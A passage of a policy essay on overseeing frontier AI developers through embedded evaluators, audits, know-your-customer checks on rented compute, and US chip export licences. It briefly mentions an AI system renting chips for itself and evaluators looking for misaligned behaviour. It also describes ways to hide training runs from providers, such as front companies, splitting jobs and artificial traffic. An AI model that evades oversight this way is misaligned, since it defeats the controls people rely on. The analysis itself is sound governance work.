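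An access condition is different because the recipient cannot amend it alone. If Anthropic's promise to pause had been a condition of its access to compute, the cloud firm could have refused to release it from the promise. But the firm might well have agreed to do so, since a customer that pauses training rents fewer chips. The firm would also have faced a version of Kaplan's argument, because a developer that expects its rivals to continue will value an alternative supplier highly.

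Anthropic continued to publish risk reports and let outsiders review them. In May 2026, METR (2026) released an original and an updated review of the February report's section on automated research. The updated review anticipated changes to the section, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match. This effect is modest and limited to the text of a report, and Anthropic had invited METR to review it.

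### Evaluators inside the companies

Reviewers can do more if they see what employees see. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That September, after the Hugging Face attack alarmed the field, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

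On October 15 Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have company equipment and office space, and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

METR's first major assessment under high access tested how well that arrangement works. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence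 that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

So a reader learns what METR concluded and roughly how much was redacted, but has to trust METR for the rest. That is still much more than a reader learns from a company's own report. The arrangement's value depends on METR's right to describe the redactions, because without it readers might not be able to tell a heavily edited report from a complete one.

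OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task.)

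Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

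Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the internals of models, has a somewhat different job. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce states that its access is not "employee-level", and critics complain that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage worried employees, who often tell inspectors where to look. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to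 speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Anthropic also acknowledges the lack of standards, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there is no settled system for funding the work. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Large joint investments at least raise the question of how willing a partner would be to publish bad news. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators, including with funding.

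None of these companies accepted evaluators in order to obtain chips. Their example shows that a developer can let evaluators in without halting its business, which weakens one objection to requiring evaluations. But we can't infer from it how a developer would treat evaluators whom a gatekeeper had imposed and who could cause it to lose its computing power.

### Auditors, and what a cloud firm could accept

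The White House is encouraging a more formal kind of inspection. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The accord is voluntary, and a company that misses the date faces no penalty. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the dates for control standards and board reviews are in January, so the companies will be hiring auditors before they have agreed on the standards for the controls.

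Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. Illinois has already gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The auditors may also need supervision. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit them, but Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance services.

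A cloud firm looking for a certificate would want a document that names a developer or model, states a definite finding, comes from someone with a reputation or money at risk, and expires after a set time. METR's reviews name the models and come from a credible source, but they give a reasoned judgement with a wide margin of uncertainty. A cloud firm could not easily use a finding of "low risk, but plausibly past the early-warning threshold" to decide whether to release 20,000 chips.

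A cloud firm that competes with the developer it rents to would also have to accept the evaluator's conclusion without being able to check the reasoning. Google, for example, both rents computing power to Anthropic and competes with it, so Anthropic would be especially unwilling to show Google evidence that it redacted to avoid helping other developers.

A certificate about process looks more practical. An evaluator could confirm to the cloud firm that it had examined a particular model before a particular date, that it received the access it asked for, and that the developer had run the tests its framework requires. Transluce plans to report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, and a contract could refer to such a standard. The cloud firm could then check whether the start-up had kept its promise to test its models,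 which it can't do from billing records, though the certificate wouldn't show whether the tests were any good.

Most cloud customers could not currently get even this. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's full-time work to answer one main question. Its verdict on the models that Anthropic had on July 15 appeared on November 5, 113 days later. By then, a start-up renting chips for 90 days would have finished training and returned them.

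## Know-your-customer checks on rented computing power

A cloud firm that can't wait months for an evaluator's report can still find out who its customers are and how much computing power they use. Banks have had to collect similar information for decades, and proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on cloud customers borrow heavily from banking procedure.

### From identity to report

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the banks' procedure for cloud firms and others that supply large amounts of computing power. For the start-up that wants 20,000 chips, a full check would go roughly like this:

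1. *Identity.* The provider collects the start-up's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors, and compares them with government registries.
2. *Beneficial ownership.* It identifies the people behind the company. The US definition covers anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly.
3. *Purpose.* The start-up explains what it wants the chips for and whether it will sublet any of them.
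4. *Risk rating.* The provider checks sanctions lists and looks for warning signs, such as money from an unclear source or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. It investigates riskier customers more closely.
5. *Continued monitoring.* It watches for changes, for example a customer that rented chips to run a model and seems to be training one.
6. *Report.* It tells the authorities about customers that fit a high-risk profile which the government has defined.

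In the second step, the provider multiplies the ownership shares along the chain. If a holding company owns 60% of the start-up and one investor owns half of the holding company, that investor's indirect share is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so the provider has to identify them. If five investors each own 20% of the start-up, none of them reaches the limit, and the provider has to identify only those who exercise substantial control. Control is much harder to establish from documents than ownership, so someone who wanted to stay hidden could split a stake among five nominees.

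None of the six steps involves checking whether the start-up's model is safe. Egan and Heim do mention one unusual safety benefit: a provider that deals only with legitimate legal entities would refuse an AI system that tried to rent chips for itself.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

When Egan and Heim wrote, US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. They opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, because it would drive customers away from American cloud firms and push China to build its own capacity. They wanted providers to find out who was renting on a large scale, so that the government could refuse particular customers.

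The checks would start at a threshold of total compute, initially about what developers had used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models had used that much. By one estimate GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train, so a company at that level could afford to comply. Providers would set alerts at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached it without having passed the check. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less compute than a frontier developer, and anyone who needs thousands of chips normally has to negotiate with a sales team in advance.

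The government would review the threshold regularly. It might have to lower the threshold as better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, or could raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models.

One part of the proposal comes close to making access conditional on a developer's conduct. If the government made the voluntary White House commitments compulsory, providers could seek confirmation that a developer followed safe development practices before giving it access to the chips. The safety requirement would then apply when the developer needs computing power. But the provider would have to rely on the developer's own statement or a certificate from someone else.

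Egan and Heim also worried that the providers themselves might not comply. They suggested a new unit in the US Department of Commerce that could make a provider pause or stop serving a customer. They also suggested substantial penalties for violations, and possibly cash rewards for employees who report them.

### Four roles for a provider

In 2024 Heim and colleagues (Egan among them) set the identity check within a wider scheme, in which a compute provider has four roles.

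| Role | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects its data centres and what customers keep there | Stops a thief from copying a developer's model weights |
| Record keeper | Keeps basic records of who used how much compute | Helps investigators trace a harmful model to its developer |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and some facts about their work | Confirms that a developer reported a run above a legal threshold |
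| Enforcer | Restricts or ends access | Refuses to run a model that lacks a required licence |

Unlike the other roles, the securer role mainly protects the developer. It still matters for access conditions, because a thief who copies the weights hasn't accepted any terms. The remaining roles build on each other. Without verification, a provider's records may contain little more than what customers chose to tell it, and a provider that enforces rules based on those records will sometimes cut off the wrong customer.

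Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the authorities as a separate task that depends on what the law requires. Their scheme also covers companies that supply their own compute, so a developer could not avoid the scheme by calling its use internal.

### What a provider can learn from the outside

Cloud firms bill for each chip by the hour, so they know how many chip-hours a customer has used without looking at any of its data. To convert chip-hours into operations, they have to assume how fast the chips ran. An H100 can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, but a large training run might achieve 40% of that. In 90 days, the start-up's 20,000 chips would do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations at full speed, or 6 × 10^25 (the figure estimated earlier) at 40%.

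Developers use some of this compute for experiments, and Egan and Heim note that their total use may be two to four times the compute of the training itself. On that basis, training the start-up's model took between 1.5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. A provider that assumed full speed and counted every hour would overstate the figure by a factor of five to ten. The error does little harm if crossing the threshold only leads to a KYC check. It matters more if crossing it places a legal duty on the developer, who could dispute the estimate with some justification.

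The provider can also try to tell training from inference. In training, thousands of chips work on the same batch of examples and exchange their results before starting the next batch. Traffic among the chips is heavy and regular, their power use tends to rise and fall together, and the job runs day and night for weeks. In inference, small groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and answer separate requests. The groups exchange little data with each other but a lot with the outside world, and demand usually drops when users are asleep. Egan and Heim suggest that providers begin with the type of cluster and how its chips are networked, which the customer normally specifies in the order.

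These signs can mislead in several ways:

- A climate simulation also keeps many chips working in step, so it can look like training.
- A developer may run a finished model around the clock to produce data for the next one. This is inference, but it has no daily rhythm and no outside users.
- The many attempts that a model makes at a task during reinforcement learning are themselves inference, so much of a training run can look like ordinary use.
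- A customer who wants to hide a training run can add artificial traffic, interrupt the job at intervals, or choose a method in which chips exchange results less often.

Reinforcement learning is probably the most awkward of these, because developers now use it heavily and the provider can misjudge it even when the developer disguises nothing.

Researchers have tried to classify jobs from such signals. The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge (2022), for instance, published labelled records of processor use from a university's computing cluster and invited others to identify the jobs. The cluster's users had no reason to disguise their work, so success on these records would be weak evidence that a method could identify jobs a customer had disguised. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the open problems. In a more convincing test, one team would be paid to hide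 training runs and another to find them, on hardware and jobs like those of a frontier developer.

Even an accurate classifier would produce many false alarms, because frontier training runs are rare. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs in a year, of which 20 are frontier training runs. If its software flags 95% of those runs and 5% of the other 980 jobs, it flags 19 frontier runs and 49 other jobs, so only 28% of its flags are correct. A provider that closed accounts on this evidence would mostly punish innocent customers. Egan and Heim would instead use the signals as a reason to ask the customer for an explanation, which seems sensible.

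### The US rule of January 2024

The US government came fairly close to requiring know-your-customer checks for cloud services. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the idea to an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, shortly after the discovery that hackers linked to Russia had broken into government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. Industry objected and the plan stalled. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI revived it and added a duty to report on large training runs.

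The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, then set out the detailed proposal in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal would have required every American cloud provider to write a customer identification programme, update it each year and certify to the department that it complied. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and kept their verification records for two years after the account closed or fell out of use. The bureau decided against requiring national identity numbers, which it considered too burdensome and unnecessary.

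Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers, which rent capacity from them and rent it out again, carry out the same checks, and drop any reseller that didn't. When a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report the customer and the training run. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out that this duty depended on what the model would be capable of, regardless of the customer's intentions or any safeguards the developer added. The Commerce Secretary could also have ordered providers to cut off a particular foreigner or, in the extreme case, everyone in a particular country.

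The proposal had a large gap as a tool for AI safety. Providers would have had to verify only foreign customers, so training runs by American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have gone unreported. The bureau also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud firms. Allison and Triolo expected the reports to touch on customers' safety testing and cybersecurity, but foreign developers would only have had to disclose these practices, not improve them. Allison and Triolo also thought that providers would have to rely on what customers told them.

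### Objections, and what became of the rule

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized companies, asked the department to withdraw the proposal. Its members had an interest in avoiding the cost, but some of its arguments were strong.

The rule defined a cloud service so broadly that the coalition thought it might include blog hosts and online storage. The bureau estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, while the coalition pointed to a census category with more than 17,000. The coalition added that a provider cannot know which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so a rule about foreigners would in practice require Americans to identify themselves too.

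According to the coalition, the department had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. A 2022 survey of banks found that their reviews took between 31 and 210 days and cost between $500 and $4,500. Even $39 is excessive for a customer who wants to start a blog. Either cost would hardly matter to the start-up, since renting 20,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour costs about $86 million. The cost objection is therefore much weaker against a high threshold like Egan and Heim's than against a rule that covers everyone.

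*Effectiveness.* A committee that advises the president on telecommunications had concluded in September 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. This is serious evidence that the rule would not achieve its original purpose. A hacker may need only a cheap server for a few days and can rent it under a stolen name. Renting 20,000 chips that way is harder, and the committee's finding, as the coalition quotes it, concerned hackers, not developers of large models.

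The coalition said that providers cannot monitor customers' workloads and so cannot know when someone is training an AI model. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably recognise large training runs from data they already have. They disagree partly because they have different kinds of provider in mind, and a small web host is in a very different position from a firm that operates giant AI clusters. But the coalition was right about the wording of the rule, because chip-hours do not show whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and the department had postponed the technical definition to a later document.

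The coalition also questioned whether the 1970s economic emergency law behind the proposal allowed the department to regulate dealings between Americans. Allison and Triolo reported unease abroad. French experts, for example, had warned President Macron that the scheme threatened trade secrets and could entrench American dominance. Allison and Triolo still expected some form of KYC to go ahead, and officials were aiming for a final rule before the end of 2024.

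AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an AI policy database, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. According to Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In*, President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the rule's reports on AI training. The rule's identity checks are based on Trump's own order of 2021.

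Some cloud firms now have to investigate who owns their customers for another reason. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a November 2026 export rule makes some licences depend on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

### How KYC has worked in finance

Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce it. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. In terms of the earlier model, p and F had been close to zero before then.

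Customers adapted too. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people began to divide their money among several accounts or days, a practice called structuring. Congress later made structuring itself a crime.

The best field test of identity checks involved firms that set up companies for clients. In *Global Shell Games*, an experiment first published in 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. They posed as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially. Under international standards, the firm should establish who the client is, normally from certified identity documents.

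The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email to firms, so that differences in the replies could be attributed to the wording. In some versions, the client was apparently harmless and came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or Australia. In others, the client came from a country with severe corruption and worked in government procurement, or came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions mentioned the international rules or offered extra money for confidentiality.

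Firms did not ask for proper identification in 48% of the replies and did not ask for any identity documents in 22%. They were less willing to help the client with apparent links to terrorism, but many largely ignored obvious signs of corruption. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering them extra money made them less likely to ask for documents. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed the standards more often than firms in the United States and Britain.

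The experiment did not test banks, and it used email enquiries rather than completed purchases, so some firms might have asked for documents later. It is still directly relevant to the cloud, because the companies these firms create are the kind a provider has to check at the second step. If nobody recorded the real owner when the company was formed, the provider has little to compare the customer's answer with. Egan and Heim hoped that a US duty to report beneficial owners, which began in January 2024, would help, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

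The anti-money-laundering system as a whole appears to stop very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime calculated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities worldwide probably seized about 0.2% of illicit funds. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) put the policy's effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1%, with compliance costs more than a hundred times the sums recovered. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. These figures are all rough because criminals hide their finances, but the system would look inefficient at seizing money unless they were wrong by a very large factor.

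Defenders of the rules can answer that seizures are the wrong measure, because a bank that turns a launderer away seizes nothing. Launderers have to pay for front companies, couriers and corrupt professionals, which makes crime less profitable, and bank records help the police convict people for the crimes that produced the money. Nobody knows how much more laundering there would be without the rules. The tax havens provide some support for this argument, because after years of international pressure their firms had become more careful than American ones. This shows that pressure can change what gatekeepers do, but not how much crime the change prevented.

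Large compute rentals are in some respects easier to check than bank transactions. Banks must find criminals among millions of customers, and stolen money can move in small amounts through many accounts. A frontier developer needs a conspicuous quantity of scarce hardware, and a government could investigate every buyer individually. However, a bank that misses one launderer has missed a tiny part of the problem, while a single missed training run might cause the harm that the checks are meant to prevent.

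### Who can get round the check

A *front company* lets a buyer hide its identity behind an acceptable name. Providers can look for unexplained funding or for data traffic to a country with which the company has declared no connection, and Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators make spot checks. A *reseller* stands between the provider and the real user. Resellers guard their customer lists as a commercial asset, so the provider often has no customer information of its own and may have to rely on the reseller to check customers properly.

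*Splitting a job* among cloud providers is the equivalent of structuring bank deposits. Using several clouds at once slows training, because the chips have to exchange results over slower connections. A developer can avoid most of that delay by using the clouds one after another. It trains on the first until it approaches the threshold, then copies the partly trained weights to the second and continues there, so each provider sees a job of permitted size.

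Providers could catch this by comparing records, but American competition law may restrict what rivals can share. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two firms find the customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists. It would miss a customer that used a different front company at each provider.

A developer that owns its computing cluster has no cloud provider to check it. Egan and Heim considered extending the scheme to such companies, which would probably need new legal authority. The company would then be keeping records on itself, so an outside inspector would have to do the checking that a cloud provider does when computing power is rented.

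When the customer is a known frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, front companies and resellers are minor concerns, because a lab that already gets its chips under its own name has little reason to hide behind another. It matters much more that labs split their rentals among suppliers or own their chips, even if they aren't trying to evade anything. The large labs rent from several firms for ordinary business reasons, and each supplier sees only its own part of the total. Anthropic's suppliers even include SpaceX, a competitor. Google and Meta train on chips that they own, which checks on rented computing power don't cover.

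A provider learns almost nothing new about such a customer from the first two steps of a KYC check. The later steps can still be useful because they create a record that the lab did not write. Suppose a lab tells a regulator that its only large training run last quarter used 5 × 10^25 operations, but its suppliers' combined records show enough chip-hours for 3 × 10^26. The difference might be inference and experiments, or it might include an undeclared training run. The regulator can ask the lab to account for it and check the answer against the suppliers' data on when the chips were running in sync.

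Chip orders also give advance notice. A lab usually reserves a large cluster well before it starts training, so evaluators would learn from a report at that stage that a new model was coming. METR didn't reach its verdict on Anthropic's July models until November. With a few months' warning, such a team could negotiate access and prepare its tests earlier.

Finally, a provider can require the lab to sign a statement that it follows its published safety framework, as Egan and Heim's scheme would allow if the commitments became law. The provider could not verify most of the statement. But if the law punished false statements, the lab would risk a penalty as well as the loss of its chips, and a whistleblower or embedded evaluator could compare what they knew with a specific document.

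## Export licences for AI chips

Know-your-customer checks on cloud services have mostly remained a proposal, but the US government already controls who can buy advanced AI chips. It has required licences to export them to China since October 2022. The law also applies to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so it can cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a trader in Malaysia resells.

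### How a licence carries conditions

An American company that wants to sell AI servers to a foreign data centre goes through roughly these steps:

1. *Classification.* The company finds its product on the government's control list. Most advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. The entry, the destination and the buyer together determine whether the sale needs a licence.
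2. *Application.* The company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the chips and names the buyer and the users it knows of. Officials from the departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application.
3. *End-use statement.* The buyer states in writing what it will do with the chips and promises not to pass them on without permission.
4. *Terms.* BIS can attach conditions to its approval, such as guards, limits on who may use the chips, and regular reports on where they are.
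5. *Inspection.* American officials can visit the buyer before BIS decides or after the chips arrive. They call this an end-use check.
6. *Penalties.* Civil fines can reach $374,474 per violation, according to Compute Law Blog, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also cut a company off from American technology.

Against a foreign buyer beyond the reach of American courts, BIS's main threat is to refuse the next shipment.

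### Total processing performance

US rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced. The formula is

TPP = 2 × M × L,

where M is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do, in trillions per second, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

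At 16 bits, Nvidia's H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, so its TPP is

2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

At 8 bits the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. The H200 uses the same processor with more memory, so its TPP should also be about 15,800. This is consistent with a January 2026 rule that gives the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000.

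The 2023 rule controlled data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones. It also closed a gap in the 2022 rule, which had depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rule with the H800, which computed as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. TPP has a similar weakness because it doesn't measure memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. The January 2026 rule therefore adds a limit on memory bandwidth.

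### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a much broader scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's nationality. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that companies from the United States and 18 allies would have kept almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes would have had almost none. Most countries, including Singapore, Israel and some members of NATO, fell in between.

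A company in one of these middle countries could have received chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Anything above that would have needed a licence, which BIS would normally have granted until the whole country had received 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. The start-up with 20,000 chips would have used 40% of its country's allowance.

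A data-centre operator could get more chips by becoming a "validated end user", which BIS said would have its own allocation, separate from its country's. In return, the operator had to meet requirements on ownership, physical security, staff, supply chains and acceptable use, keep records and submit to audits. Operators from allied countries could use a more generous version if they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in allied countries and put no more than 7% in any one middle country. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

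The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies from allied countries could send such weights to many places without a licence if the receiving facility met security standards. The rule applied to these models wherever developers had trained them, provided they had used controlled chips. Gibson Dunn's lawyers doubted that BIS could enforce this abroad, or that foreign developers would know about it.

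Open weights were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best open one. It makes sense not to license a file that anyone can download, but the exemption meant that a developer could have avoided the control by publishing its weights. As a safety condition, the rule would therefore have been strictest for developers that kept their weights private.

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives May 15, 2025 as the rule's main compliance date and January 15, 2026 as the date for data centres' baseline security obligations. BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out whether data centres would have improved their security to get more chips.

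### Terms for China

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on selling China chips up to about the level of the H200. It had previously refused licences for these sales by default. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications case by case if the exporter makes a long list of certifications.

Several of the licence conditions protect American customers. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay orders in the United States or take factory capacity from them. It must also show that the total processing performance (TPP) of a product shipped to China is no more than half the total received by American customers. If American customers have received 400,000 H200s, for instance, China can receive up to 200,000.

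The exporter must also certify that the chips will not go to military users or be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must describe the buyer's physical security and know-your-customer procedures, and list any remote users from China and seven other places.

An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in the sale beyond its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. These independence rules are stricter than any yet imposed on evaluators of AI models. But the laboratory tests only the chips, to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter stated.

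One certification requires a buyer that rents out computing power not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees. The buyer also must not let prohibited users access an algorithm trained on the chips. A breach would mean copying a file inside China, where American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation even to visit a building, so the chance of detection (p in the earlier model) must be very low.

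Chinese companies can also buy chips for data centres in other countries. BIS had required licences for these sales since November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule absorbed that requirement for the most powerful chips. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated on May 31, 2026 that it did. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the administration had left an opening for about a year, and that it was unclear how many chips had been exported through it. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

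### Terms for the Gulf

The Gulf states are close US partners that also trade with China, and they want to build some of the world's largest data centres. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

The United Arab Emirates got broader terms in July 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a list of approved recipients that can import AI chips without a licence if every user of the chips is also on the list. The list includes UAE government agencies, local subsidiaries of some large American cloud firms and two Emirati AI companies. The two companies' approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless they "become US companies" by then or BIS decides otherwise. The rule does not define that phrase,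 which might mean moving their headquarters or selling a controlling stake. Either would be a much bigger change than most gatekeepers ask for.

The UAE also reaffirmed its commitment to match its investments with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Morgan Lewis expects the rule to serve as a template for other partners, and notes that some Emirati companies have already built compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion (passing chips to someone BIS hasn't approved). These systems are reasonable evidence that conditions on chips can change what a recipient does, at least when the recipient wants more chips and the requirement is specific.

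### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export.

BIS published a rule on November 19, 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using remote access to get around the export controls. It took effect the same day, though the public can comment until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Other bodies do not usually write rules that BIS has to enforce.

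The rule covers only exports, and regulates the renting of computing power indirectly. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under US arms embargoes, which include China. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. This makes ignorance less of an advantage than it was for Prodigy's rivals in the 1990s.

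*The threshold.* Computing power is significant above 12,000,000 TPP in total. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of roughly 54,000, based on its peak speed at 4 bits, so about 220 of them reach the threshold.

If each of the 760 H100s sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier example, together they do about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and about 10^25 in a year. That is far too little to train a frontier model in 2026. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. That would take about five months on 760 chips of the same speed, so the threshold still allows enough chips to train a capable model.

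If an operator's data centres are linked, it has to add their computing power together when checking it against the threshold. For example, an operator might rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers in each of two data centres. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the total of 15.8 million is above it. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Operators will probably argue about what this covers, since most cloud firms connect their sites in some way. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

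Export law treats a change in the use or user of a controlled item within a country as a "transfer", even if nobody moves the item. If a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, it needs a licence for the change. A later owner who had no part in the original sale would need one too. The licence requirement therefore still applies after the chips are sold, but BIS has to find out about the new user to enforce it.

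*Existing services.* Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The threat should work best against operators that plan to keep buying American chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments are contestable. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object.

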